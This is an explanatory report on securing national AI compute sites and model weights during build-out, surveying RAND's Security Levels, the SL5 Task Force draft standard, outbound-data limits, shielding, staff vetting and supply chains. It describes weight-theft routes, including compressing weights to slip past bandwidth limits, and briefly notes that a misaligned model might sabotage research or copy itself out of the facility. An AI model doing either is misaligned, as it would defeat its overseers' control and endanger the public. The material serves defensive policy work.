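# Security obligations for national AI compute and model-weight facilities during early build-out

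## What the facilities hold, who might attack them and how they are built

Security obligations for national AI facilities are duties to protect the AI models at very large computing sites from theft and sabotage. A law, lease, grant or contract can place these duties on the people who build and run the sites. Governments lease land to such sites, fund them and sometimes own them, and each role gives a government some say over a site's security. Governments have to use much of that say during early build-out, the period from choosing a site until the whole facility runs under its final security rules. This includes any time when finished halls operate beside unfinished ones.

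Companies already have commercial reasons to guard their models, so the need for outside security obligations is debatable. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that these reasons are not enough because an AI company bears only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its systems. If a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in wartime, the company's profits do not suffer in peacetime. Competition adds to the problem because a firm that spends heavily on security is at a disadvantage to rivals that do not.

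### Clusters and weights

An AI compute cluster is a large group of AI chips linked so that they can train or run models together. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides such a site into four zones. The computing zone holds the chips, the storage zone holds training data and models, the access zone receives requests from outside, and administrators configure and monitor everything from the management zone. Fast links join the chips within a rack, and another network joins the racks, so that tens of thousands of chips can work as one system. The chips constantly exchange partial results during training, so a single failed machine can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks.

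Some sites train models, and others only run finished models for users, which is called inference. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built inference sites that could withstand attacks by advanced states. An inference site needs a working copy of each model it runs, so a thief has as much to gain there as at a training site.

What the thief wants is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model. The file is large by office standards and small by the standards of a data centre. Take a model with one trillion parameters (a parameter is one learned number) and store each in two bytes:

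1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

A model-weight file of about two terabytes fits on a portable drive. Copying it takes about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, and about six months over one limited to one megabit per second. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), describes the file's size as an advantage for the defender, because large transfers are easier to notice and block. The report's stricter recommendations include hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

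A copy of a model's weights is worth stealing because nearly all the cost of a model comes before the file exists, and a thief avoids that cost. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, against less than half a cent to generate about 750 words with a finished model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND reckons that to use the file, an attacker needs only enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the attacker may be able to work out from the weights. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on AI security, notes in *Security* (2025) that a thief can also strip out the developer's safety training, and that the developer then has no control over who uses the model or for what.

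RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model's weights if the developer has published them, because anyone can download them. Sabotage is still a risk at a site that holds only open models.

### Four kinds of harm

Most security proposals start from the risk that model weights will be stolen. Duties to prevent theft cover who can reach the machines, which software may access the weights and how much data can leave the building.

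Protecting research methods from theft needs a different approach. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), covers the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. According to the report, such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A method may be a few lines of code or something a researcher mentions at a party, so limiting outgoing data does little to contain it. The report's main remedy is to divide up knowledge so that few people hold all of it. A stolen method is harder to use than a stolen file, since the thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers, but it can improve every later model the thief trains. Much of this knowledge is held in offices and homes far from the site, which is a problem for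 a government setting terms for a building.

An attacker can tamper with a model's training without stealing anything. Guo and Tomlinson list the poisoning of training data among the main threats to AI data centres, and they cite research in which attackers disturbed the memory of graphics chips and badly reduced a model's accuracy. Suitable security duties would cover the origin of data, the integrity of parts and software, and human approval before a changed model is used.

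Physical disruption aims to stop the machines, which an attacker can do by targeting the power supply or cooling without entering a data hall. Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to grow if two states come close to automating AI research at the same time, because the side that loses weeks might never catch up. That is conjecture about a situation nobody has yet seen, but the equipment is vulnerable whether or not it is correct. Protecting the equipment requires spare capacity, guarded substations and protected control systems, and these duties fall partly on people who never handle a model. Guo and Tomlinson's draft offers little to a landowner or builder because it leaves the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain, the staff and the control systems for power and cooling to a separate NIST effort.

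### The five Security Levels

Most current discussion of how much protection is enough uses a scale from RAND's 2024 report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways an attacker might get at model weights, in nine categories. These range from unpatched software and guessed passwords to bribery, armed break-in and military takeover. The experts then helped score how feasible each one is for five classes of attacker, and RAND defined a Security Level to match each class.

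| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough effort behind one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access |
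| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades |

The levels are cumulative, but the steps between them are uneven. An SL5 attacker has a hundred times the budget of an SL4 attacker. RAND says a site at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attacker, but that one could at most "plausibly" claim that an SL5 site stops most such operations. The evidence is also weaker at the higher levels. RAND's experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed much more about states, whose operations seldom become public. The SL4 and SL5 entries are best read as pooled expert judgement, which RAND thinks may understate the threat.

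An ordinary commercial data centre could meet most of the building requirements at the lower levels. SL2 calls for guards and a visitor log, and SL3 adds regular sweeps for intruders and unauthorised devices. The structure and equipment begin to matter more at SL4, which requires protecting the weight store against eavesdropping and simple TEMPEST attacks, which pick up radio or electrical signals that leak information from equipment. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, observes that data-centre standards rarely recommend enough protection of this kind outside classified sites.

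RAND says its security-level benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it limits them to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. A lease whose only security requirement was "SL4" would therefore set no rules on tampering or physical disruption.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later extended the scale to research methods, with 44 routes of attack in place of 38. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for the top level as an overlay, a document that adds to or changes a general control catalogue for one kind of system. It modifies NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general list of security controls. The Foundation for American Innovation also recommends the overlay approach until a dedicated AI standard exists. Much of this literature comes from a small group of people. Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024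 report, also co-wrote the 2026 report on methods and the essay that calls for a national push to SL5. Shared authorship helps to keep the terms consistent, but it also means that the documents that agree on the scale are not independent tests of it.

For physical security, the SL5 draft borrows from the rules for a SCIF, a room or building approved for handling highly classified US intelligence. The directive ICD 705 and its technical specifications set the requirements for building, guarding and approving one. This approval, called accreditation, is a formal decision that a facility meets its security standard and may begin to hold protected material. In an AI facility that material would include the model weights, so an accreditation rule can determine the earliest date a data hall can start its intended work.

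### Four kinds of national facility

"National" can describe quite different arrangements, and a government's means of imposing a duty vary with them.

The state has the most direct control over a facility it owns, because it writes the specification and decides who enters. It can own a facility without having civil servants run it. Nevo proposes government-owned sites that public-private partnerships would operate, on the model of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories.

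When a private facility is on public land, the state is its landlord. The state can refuse to sign a lease without security terms, but it must negotiate any later changes to them.

A private facility with state support may stand on private land and draw on grants, loans, cheap power or quicker permits. Its security duties are a condition of that support. Thiergart suggests, for example, that governments could make access to cheaper electricity depend on meeting a given security level. A company that can forgo the support can avoid the duties, unless a general law imposes them. A site with both a public lease and a subsidy falls into both categories.

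When a national AI project is hosted abroad, the host country's law governs the land, the police and often the guards, so the home government has to work through contracts, export licences and agreements between states. The RAND scale fits this case badly because most of its analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign service working in secret. RAND warns that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services use the power of the state on their own territory. In such a country, the same SL4 measures would give less protection than at home.

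### From site choice to first weights

A developer first looks for a site with power, cooling, network connections and room to grow. The choice of site also determines how far the fence can stand from the data halls and who the neighbours are. The landowner can owe a duty at this stage, such as disclosing who else has rights of way or access to buried cables. A government landowner can also reject a site on security grounds.

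The next contract is the lease, which binds only the parties who sign it, usually the landowner and the developer. Builders or operators who arrive two years later sign different contracts, and the security terms bind them only if the developer repeats those terms in each one.

Engineers settle the layout of walls, cable routes, ducts and plant rooms during design, and leaked drawings stay useful to an attacker for as long as the building stands. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) warns that mistakes in design and construction can weaken the finished facility, and it advises owners to share sensitive design information only with people who need it. That duty falls most naturally on the developer, and through the developer on its architects and engineers.

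The builder then puts up the shell, with a large and changing workforce. There are no weights to steal yet, but someone could hide a device in a void or inside a wall that nobody will reopen. Contractors for power and cooling follow with transformers, generators, chillers and their control systems. RAND's description of SL3 extends supply-chain security as far as the air conditioners, even though such equipment looks like ordinary building services. NPSA's *Data hall risks for owners* also highlights the openings where ventilation equipment and cable runs enter and leave a hall.

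The chip supplier becomes involved when chips are installed. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers, including states, target servers, chips and network equipment to plant hidden access, and that demand for AI hardware has left the supply chain concentrated and poorly secured. Malicious changes to firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device, can remain even after the operating system is completely reinstalled. The supplier can have a duty to account for the equipment until it arrives, and the operator a duty to check it before switching it on.

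During testing, the operator runs the power, cooling and network under load, then runs trial computing jobs. Any accreditation should happen at this stage, before valuable material arrives. For the most secure facilities, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect specialised construction, accreditation and coordination with government to take years in some cases.

Finally, the AI company loads its first weights, and from that day a thief could steal them. The company has more control over that date than anyone else involved, so a duty to withhold the weights until the operator has finished certain checks would most naturally fall on the company.

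Large sites usually go through these stages more than once. Developers open them one hall at a time, because installed chips would earn nothing if they sat idle until the whole site was finished. The first hall may be in use for training a model while crews pour foundations for the fourth, and the two may share a gate, a substation, a cooling loop or a cable duct. When a later hall is ready, engineers connect it to the network of the halls already in use, which changes part of a system that has already been checked.

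The overlap also makes it less clear who is responsible for what. In a finished site the division is fairly simple. NPSA makes the data-centre operator responsible for the security of the hall and notes that the owners of the data may add further layers. NPSA's *Data Centre Security* reminds owners that the risk plans of customers and operators depend on each other. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way trust problem even in a finished site, where users want their data private, model owners want their weights safe and operators want protection from malicious code that tenants bring in. A half-built site adds the landowner, the developer, the builder and the chip supplier. A crew digging a trench for the fourth hall answers to the builder, who answers to the developer, and the AI company whose weights are in the first hall may have no contract with the builder or the developer.

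## The case for designing in protection against states from the start

When a site opens one hall at a time, its owners have to decide early how strong an attacker the finished facility should withstand. The SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Thiergart helps lead, argues that they should plan for the strongest attackers. The group started in March 2025 and includes about 100 engineers and security specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre operators.

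Thiergart and colleagues argue that a site that may need SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has to start preparing now, because shielded buildings, suitable chips and vetted staff take years to obtain. They maintain that operators cannot add these capabilities to a finished building or system at short notice once the need becomes urgent.

### An option to switch on later

The Task Force wants AI companies to do the slow preparation for SL5 early enough that they could activate the full regime within six months of choosing to. It does not expect sites to operate at SL5 today. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, gives the target as three to six months. Nevo makes a similar case for the United States as a whole and argues that having the tools ready does not in itself slow AI progress. That argument is easier to accept for software than for buildings, because a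 shielded hall costs more than an ordinary one even if SL5 is never activated. The Task Force's draft standard does not estimate the extra cost.

The target years come from forecasts about AI research. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard mainly for a company that is close to automating its own research and development. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI may be one or two years from building its own successor. They argue that at that point a leading model earns more through internal research than through sales to customers, and rival states have strong reasons to steal or sabotage it. The forecast also explains why the protected network has no connection to the internet, which might work for an internal research programme but not for a chatbot business.

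AI companies were far from SL5 when the Task Force began. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed informally that most leading companies were finishing SL2 or moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 measures. He had to guess because companies do not publish their levels. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, without a change of course, AI research will probably be automated before anyone reaches SL5.

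Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, wrote in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that security "can't be bolted on later", because essential infrastructure takes years to obtain and nobody can rework a chip design overnight. Edouard Harris warned in TIME's *Exclusive Report* that the country could end up with dozens of stranded sites that are impossible to retrofit to the necessary level. The brothers had some basis for concern, having visited a working data centre with former special forces personnel and spoken to officials and operators. But "dozens" is a prediction, and neither they nor the Task Force have published a comparison of what the same protection costs before and after construction.

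### What version 0.1 covers

The Task Force published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026 and updated the online edition in June. Thiergart and colleagues count 43 controls in 10 families. Eleven controls deal with networks and communications, and nine deal with supply chains. Only three come from the physical family, because most of the building requirements have no equivalent in NIST SP 800-53 and appear in a separate chapter.

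The draft is deliberately incomplete. It covers only measures with long lead times, and it says that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. The planned full version will build on Impact Level 6, the US defence department's rules for cloud systems that hold secret information. A site could therefore meet all 43 controls in the draft and still fall short of SL5, so copying the list into a lease would not be enough to require SL5.

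Its threat model is wider than the one behind RAND's scale. The attacker is the same, but the protected assets include research, software, and a model's inputs and outputs as well as its weights. An attacker could poison the inputs or use the outputs to train an imitation. Each company decides which of its models need this protection and so count as "covered models". A government that wanted to protect a particular model would have to decide separately whether it qualifies.

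Thiergart and colleagues also count the AI model as a possible insider, because a misaligned or compromised model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the facility. They add no special measures against this yet because they argue that defences against states mostly cover it. The draft covers physical disruption less thoroughly. Availability is one of its stated objectives, but none of its 43 controls requires spare power or cooling.

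### The isolated network and its weight enclaves

All work on covered models takes place on the SL5 Network, which is air-gapped, meaning that it has no connection to outside networks. The design allows the network to include remote offices, for example in San Francisco, and other data centres, as long as every location meets the same physical standard. Encrypted links join the locations, and each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one maker's product does not expose the traffic.

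A weight enclave is the most isolated part of the network, where systems have direct access to protected model weights. Training, fine-tuning, inference and research into a model's inner workings all happen there because they need to read the weights. Staff must test and cryptographically sign every program before it can run in an enclave, so researchers cannot write and run code there interactively, which is how most of them work now.

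Applying those rules everywhere would slow research badly, so the design limits them to small enclaves and allows freer work elsewhere. A covered model can devise an experiment and write the code for it inside an enclave, but the experiment runs elsewhere on the SL5 Network, in a confined environment with no direct access to the weights. How well this works will depend on how much everyday research needs access to the weights.

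### The limit on outbound data

An enclave has to send something out, if only answers and results. Thiergart and colleagues assume that an attacker may get past every other defence, so they require the kind of hardware limit on outgoing data that RAND recommended. Such a limit works even when nobody notices the attack. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte per second:

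2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

Both figures are illustrative. The paper leaves each organisation to set the threshold according to the size of its models and the attackers it fears. The calculation assumes that the thief uses the whole connection for 23 days, which would block all legitimate traffic and probably attract attention. A thief who used only a tenth of the capacity would need about 230 days.

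The method depends on the weights being much larger than the useful output, which is true for text. One megabyte per second is enough for roughly 170,000 English words every second. The authors acknowledge that an enclave with larger outputs would need other controls. They also suggest ways to send less, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or sending only the plan of an experiment for a weaker model to carry out.

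Compression can help both operators and attackers. According to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), text generally compresses better than weights, so operators could set tighter limits without harming users. The paper proposes that the most capable models answer only short, size-limited questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full text. However, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could shrink the weights by 16 to 100 times with little loss of performance. At 16 times, the 23 days in the example become about a day and a half, and the operator would have to cut the limit to a sixteenth to restore the original time. A limit based on a model's uncompressed size would therefore be far too high.

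Limits of this kind are already in commercial use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) names Anthropic as a company that uses them. But an online service has to leave room for its customers' traffic, so it cannot set the limit as low as an air-gapped enclave could.

Limits on network traffic will not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, and they will do little to protect research methods. The design relies on its physical and staff controls for both.

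### Why one enclave means one site

Each weight enclave must be in a single physical facility. A company may have several enclaves, but it may not connect them directly by network, and anything too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted drives.

This rule conflicts with training one model across several sites. During training, groups of chips work on different data and then combine their corrections to the model, known as gradients. A full gradient contains one number for every parameter, so it is about as large as the weight file. For a model with a trillion parameters, a single exchange between two sites at one megabyte per second would take around 23 days, and a training run normally needs many thousands of exchanges.

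Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across sites may be infeasible under their rule. They suggest one speculative workaround, in which sites would do reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts at a task) and exchange gradients once a day on physical drives. RAND's design avoids the conflict because it covers only inference, not training.

The rule could be relaxed if long-distance links were trustworthy, but the paper leaves open whether anyone can secure such a link against the most capable states, even with several certified encryption devices in a row. It lists this among its three most important open questions and calls for evidence either way. Until the question is settled, a company that wants to train at SL5 should assume that the whole run must fit on one site. The power available at that site would then cap the size of the run, which gives a government a reason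 to prefer one large parcel of land to several scattered ones.

The draft does not define what counts as one facility, but it provides for encrypted enclave traffic between buildings, so a campus of several halls may qualify. It is also undecided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A developer planning four halls would want both questions settled before laying cable between them.

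### The enclosure and its shielding

Every machine with a network path to protected information must be in an area called a Red Zone. The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier built to SCIF standards. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and they must stay shut and be shielded. Each opening for air, power or fire suppression must preserve the barrier, which is demanding in a building that has to bring in electricity and remove heat.

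Other requirements cover people and signals:

- Every entrance and exit has a mantrap, a small lobby with two interlocking doors that stops one person from following another in.
- The walls block sound well enough to prevent eavesdropping from outside.
- Shielding keeps radio signals inside, and separate power conditioning prevents an attacker from learning about the computing by studying the electricity supply.
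- All equipment uses cables, with no wireless devices, cameras or microphones.
- Racks that process covered models have a second layer of shielding, which reduces the power of a leaking signal by a factor of ten billion over a wide range of frequencies.

The rules also affect where a site can be. Under ICD 705, guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is accessible in the room, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. Running servers are hard to lock in containers, so the 5-minute limit seems more likely to apply. A remote site would then need its own guard force rather than an agreement with the nearest police station.

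Much of this has to go into the architect's drawings, and the draft calls for builders to engineer the TEMPEST shielding into the structure as far as practicable. But the specification is not yet fixed, so an architect could not price a building from the current draft. It requires "an applicable subset" of ICD 705, which depends on whether a site needs protection only against the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also against sabotage and the theft of research methods. It also leaves open how much shielding the racks need and how far separate Red Zones may share power, cooling and fire suppression.

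The government accredits a SCIF, but under the draft the company's own chief security officer or the site's security manager would accredit a Red Zone. The draft leaves open whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. There is good reason to doubt it, because the person who decides when a hall may open works for the company that loses money while it stays shut. A government landlord could insist on an outside accreditor, if it had one with the right skills and enough time.

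### Chips that do not trust their own server

In an ordinary server, a general-purpose processor called the host controls the AI chips and can read their memory. An attacker who takes over the host can therefore read the weights. The draft requires AI chips that protect their data even when an attacker controls the host. Data arrives at the chip encrypted. The chip blocks the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything, runs the computation, encrypts the results and only then restores the host's access.

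That sequence requires several hardware features. Each chip has a secret identity from the factory and can prove to a distant computer that it is genuine and runs approved firmware. It runs only code with a valid signature. Links between chips are encrypted, and the parts that handle unencrypted data resist physical tampering.

Current chips have gaps in their protection. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a secure area in the host processor to isolate memory, so the chip does not control that isolation alone. They add that commercial chip makers leave physical attacks out of their threat models. An attacker might also combine several approved operations into a sequence that leaks data, which present chips cannot prevent. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the chip's firmware checks that operations occur in an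 approved order. A company could also restrict itself to large, pre-checked blocks of code, which would not need the chip maker's help but would complicate its software.

Chip designers have to include the hardware security features before manufacturing begins, so buyers need to request them years in advance. A landlord or funding agency probably has the least influence here, since one site's order may not change a chip maker's plans. The paper lists as an open question whether suitable chips will exist in time, and a developer cannot resolve it by building earlier. If those chips do not arrive by 2028, a site with perfect physical security could still miss SL5.

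### Five tiers of staff

The draft sorts every job into one of five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, which are separate from the Security Levels. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the few custodians who handle the weights. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. Higher levels add interviews with the employee and with referees, closer monitoring, and more personal obligations, such as reporting foreign contacts at SenL-3 and accepting restrictions on later employment at SenL-5. The company rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

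SenL-5 staff must escort everyone else who enters a Red Zone, including SenL-4 staff and equipment vendors, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A company therefore needs more SenL-5 staff than it has custodians. If a cooling engineer has to work in a Red Zone all night, SenL-5 staff must be there all night too. Ongoing construction next door creates similar problems.

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* expresses doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop the most capable foreign intelligence services. Its March text presented five screening tiers as the best a private company could do and said that government help might prove necessary. The revised control sets out two paths. On the first, the government investigates staff under its existing powers, which gives the strongest assurance but may need new law. On the second, companies use the private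 tier system, which they can start without the government, though shared government information would improve it greatly.

Government clearances and private vetting both pose difficulties. Thiergart argued in 2025 that US clearances take too long for the AI industry and that companies depend on many technical staff who are not US citizens, some of them irreplaceable. She also thought that the strict division of information usual in government programmes would reduce productivity too much. Private vetting is quicker to start, but the draft leaves unresolved how to screen foreign nationals to an equal standard and how much monitoring the law permits in California and Illinois. The question is particularly difficult for California because some of the protected network's users are expected to be in San Francisco.

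A vetting programme also takes a long time to set up. It needs investigators, legal advice and people who can judge doubtful cases, and an employer cannot rush several hundred engineers through it in the month before a hall opens. It is perhaps the cheapest preparation in the draft for a company to begin, because it requires no construction, and it would also be useful at lower Security Levels.

### Suppliers and incoming data

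For hardware, the draft mostly refers to existing guidance. Ten of the 43 controls are instructions to apply NIST's general guide to supply-chain risk, with at most a few sentences of adaptation. Companies would keep an inventory of suppliers, use more than one source where possible and pass security terms down to subcontractors, looking as far as fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. Inspectors would examine critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards. Companies would also test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, to check that the memory isolation works and that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

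These measures suit markets with many suppliers, but only a few companies supply leading AI chips. The paper acknowledges this and calls for other safeguards where a buyer has no alternative source.

Thiergart and colleagues treat outside data as another kind of supply. Training text, images and code can all carry hidden attacks, so everything new first goes to a staging area physically separate from internal systems, where automated tools screen it and people review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues say the best available defences are inadequate against sophisticated attackers, and they want companies to fund research into better ones. Air-gapping the network does not solve this problem, because a research programme still needs fresh data and someone has to bring it in.

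Government involvement would widen the choice of equipment as well as improve vetting. Federal agencies and their contractors can buy encryption devices that the National Security Agency has certified to a higher standard than the one in the draft. Contractors can also use the Trusted Foundry programme, which supplies some components from approved chip factories. A national site with a government contract might therefore reach a level of protection that a purely private one could not.

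### How firm the six-month target is

No one has yet brought a working AI site up to SL5, let alone in six months. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of a leading model and defend it against a determined top-tier state. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that Thiergart's SL5 team is now building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres with leading AI companies. Those trials could show how much of the work can be done in six months.

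The switch would be a large undertaking even at a well-prepared site. The company would have to cut the protected network off from the internet, move its covered models into enclaves, and get every program that touches them tested and signed. Researchers would lose tools they use daily. If the site was also serving customers, the company would have to move that service elsewhere or end it. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether inference could continue at SL5 at all.

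To be ready by 2028, developers who take the advice need to settle the shape of the enclosure and order long-lead equipment while the Task Force is still deciding how much shielding is enough and how to separate an enclave from its neighbours. If they build to the strictest reading, they may pay for protection that the final standard does not require, but if they build to a looser one, they may face the expensive retrofit that early preparation was supposed to avoid.

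## The case for a baseline now and stricter levels later

Advocates of a phased approach want governments to begin with familiar duties that operators could meet within about a year, such as encrypting weight files, limiting who can open them and searching data halls for hidden devices. Governments would then tighten the requirements as models become more capable. Operators cannot yet find out some of what the stricter levels will involve, such as how much shielding an SL5 rack will need.

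Expert opinion gives some support to starting low. In RAND's 2024 report, experts differed only over details of SL3 measures but disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A government that wrote SL5 into law today would be taking a side in that dispute.

Basic measures also protect the value of expensive ones. RAND points out that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A shielded hall does little good if a second copy of the weights is stored on an ordinary office server. RAND therefore advises most organisations to get one level working well before they spend heavily on the next.

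It makes an exception for organisations that have to climb several levels within a few years, and recommends that they identify the slow measures at the higher levels and start on them in parallel. A national site that expects to hold leading models probably falls under that exception. Its owner could phase in most duties but would still have to make some decisions about the building early.

### RAND's list for SL3

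RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders. It is six times as long as the SL5 draft, which leaves out ordinary security measures.

RAND's researchers adapted the controls from NIST SP 800-53 to counter 31 attack routes that they consider highly feasible. The 2024 report's longer list included military takeover, which criminal gangs will not attempt. The researchers also wanted organisations to be able to phase in the controls within six to twelve months. An operator that started on the day of publication, 25 August 2026, would finish between late February and late August 2027. A measure that takes three years to build does not fit that timetable, however useful it might be.

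A separate RAND catalogue of AI security controls calls for encrypting weights and limiting access by role. If the encryption key is stored elsewhere, a thief who pulls a drive from a rack can't read the weights on it. A researcher might be allowed to run a model but not copy it, while a network engineer might not be allowed to do either.

In a summary of its first report, RAND (2024) also urged companies to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. This is difficult because a training run regularly saves checkpoints, snapshots of the unfinished model that let the run restart after a failure. A 60-day run that saved one every four hours would produce 360. If each took up two terabytes and the operator deleted none, it would have 720 terabytes of checkpoints to protect from theft.

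RAND's other advice included hiring outsiders to attack the system, setting up a programme to detect disloyal staff and cutting the number of people with access to the weights. Some of its experts said the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A regulator could avoid choosing a figure by requiring the company to list everyone with access and justify each person's need for it.

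RAND said in 2024 that companies had not widely adopted any of these measures but could put them all in place within a year. That estimate looks optimistic for at least one of them, confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted and isolated even from the operator while a program uses it. The full report described the technology as immature and not ready for production, and placed it in SL4. The timetable for the 262 controls is also a design target. Meeting it may be harder at a half-built site than at a finished one, because the network and staff are still changing.

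Some AI companies should be able to meet the baseline. RAND thinks that most leading developers may already follow the lower-level practices for protecting research methods. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to securing their weights against cybercrime groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. A binding baseline would make it possible to check whether the first group keeps its commitments, and would probably require more new work from the second.

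### A standard that rises in phases

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposes a single standard that includes the phases. Its paper *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, draws on interviews with and advice from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It recommends that Western governments start with a baseline of current best practice and then add levels that could withstand attacks by sophisticated states. Governments could write the standard into purchasing and export rules, and companies could use it to show insurers, investors and customers how secure they are.

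The later phases depend partly on technology that is not ready. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich suspect that today's AI chips are poorly defended against side-channel attacks, in which someone works out secret keys by measuring a device's power use or radio emissions. Independent researchers have trouble checking this because the designs are secret. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich want public money for research on side-channel attacks, tampering with hardware before delivery and ways to stop weights leaving a site. They suggest that DARPA, the US defence research agency, create two programme manager posts for hardware and supply-chain security.

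They also want AI companies to tell governments about break-ins and near misses. OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no link to a foreign government. Reports of such incidents would help a government decide when to move to the next phase, instead of largely guessing.

IAPS largely agrees with the SL5 Task Force that some protections have to go into the building at the outset. The two differ more over what an operator should have to do in the first year, and over whether to define the top level before the lower ones are working. To be consistent, the first phase of an IAPS-style standard would have to require developers to leave room for later protections, even if nobody installs them yet.

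### Where current standards fall short

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined several widely used standards that a government could require instead of spending time writing its own, including NIST SP 800-53, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the SOC 2 audit scheme. It found that they work well in the settings they were designed for, but that those settings do not include AI training.

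Conventional security inspects data at the boundary, where it enters and leaves, but most data in a training cluster moves between chips inside the building, at speeds that ordinary monitoring tools may not be able to handle. The internal network often has no point where an operator could inspect or block traffic, so an intruder who gets past the boundary may meet few further checks.

The management network is another weak spot. Each server contains a small separate processor, the baseboard management controller, that lets administrators restart and reconfigure the machine remotely. Guo and Tomlinson note that this controller works independently of the main operating system and can install firmware. An attacker who took over the management network could spread through the whole cluster. The Foundation wants operators to isolate this network and treat it as their most sensitive system.

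The Foundation also found that existing standards pay too little attention to checkpoints, each of which is a portable copy of the model. Responding to an attack is also harder than on an office network, where staff can usually isolate a suspicious machine with little disruption. Isolating one in the middle of training may stop the run. If a cluster has 100,000 chips and each would rent for $2 an hour, a one-day pause costs $4.8 million. The person who has to order the pause needs the authority to do so before an incident, and a baseline could require the company to grant it.

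As a stopgap, the Foundation recommends an overlay that would start from NIST's control set for high-impact systems. The Foundation studied only training sites with one owner and one tenant. A national site that rents halls to several companies, or runs models for the public, would need further controls to keep the tenants apart.

NIST has begun work on its own answer. Guo and Tomlinson's July 2026 draft, numbered SP 800-239, makes recommendations in six areas:

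- **Outside access:** Operators should log requests and responses, and watch for customers who use a model's answers to train an imitation.
- **Monitoring:** They should track who uses each model and dataset, and keep records that auditors can check.
- **Trust:** They should verify every user, device and program continuously, and use hardware that checks software before it runs.
- **Human approval:** A person should authorise critical steps, such as putting a new model into service.
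- **Fault tolerance:** Training should be able to continue when individual machines fail.
- **Design:** Security and ways to verify it should be part of the project from the beginning.

The draft has no numbered controls or graded levels, so an inspector could not use it to pass or fail a site. It mentions limits on outgoing data only as an option for some high-security centres. It would be even less useful to a landlord, since it does not cover the building, the staff or the supply chain.

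Guo and Tomlinson invited comments on the AI draft until 25 September 2026, and NIST does not appear to have issued a later version. For scientific supercomputers, NIST published a threat analysis and then an overlay of specific controls. The AI draft corresponds to the threat analysis, so an overlay might come next, but probably not in time for anyone signing a lease this winter.

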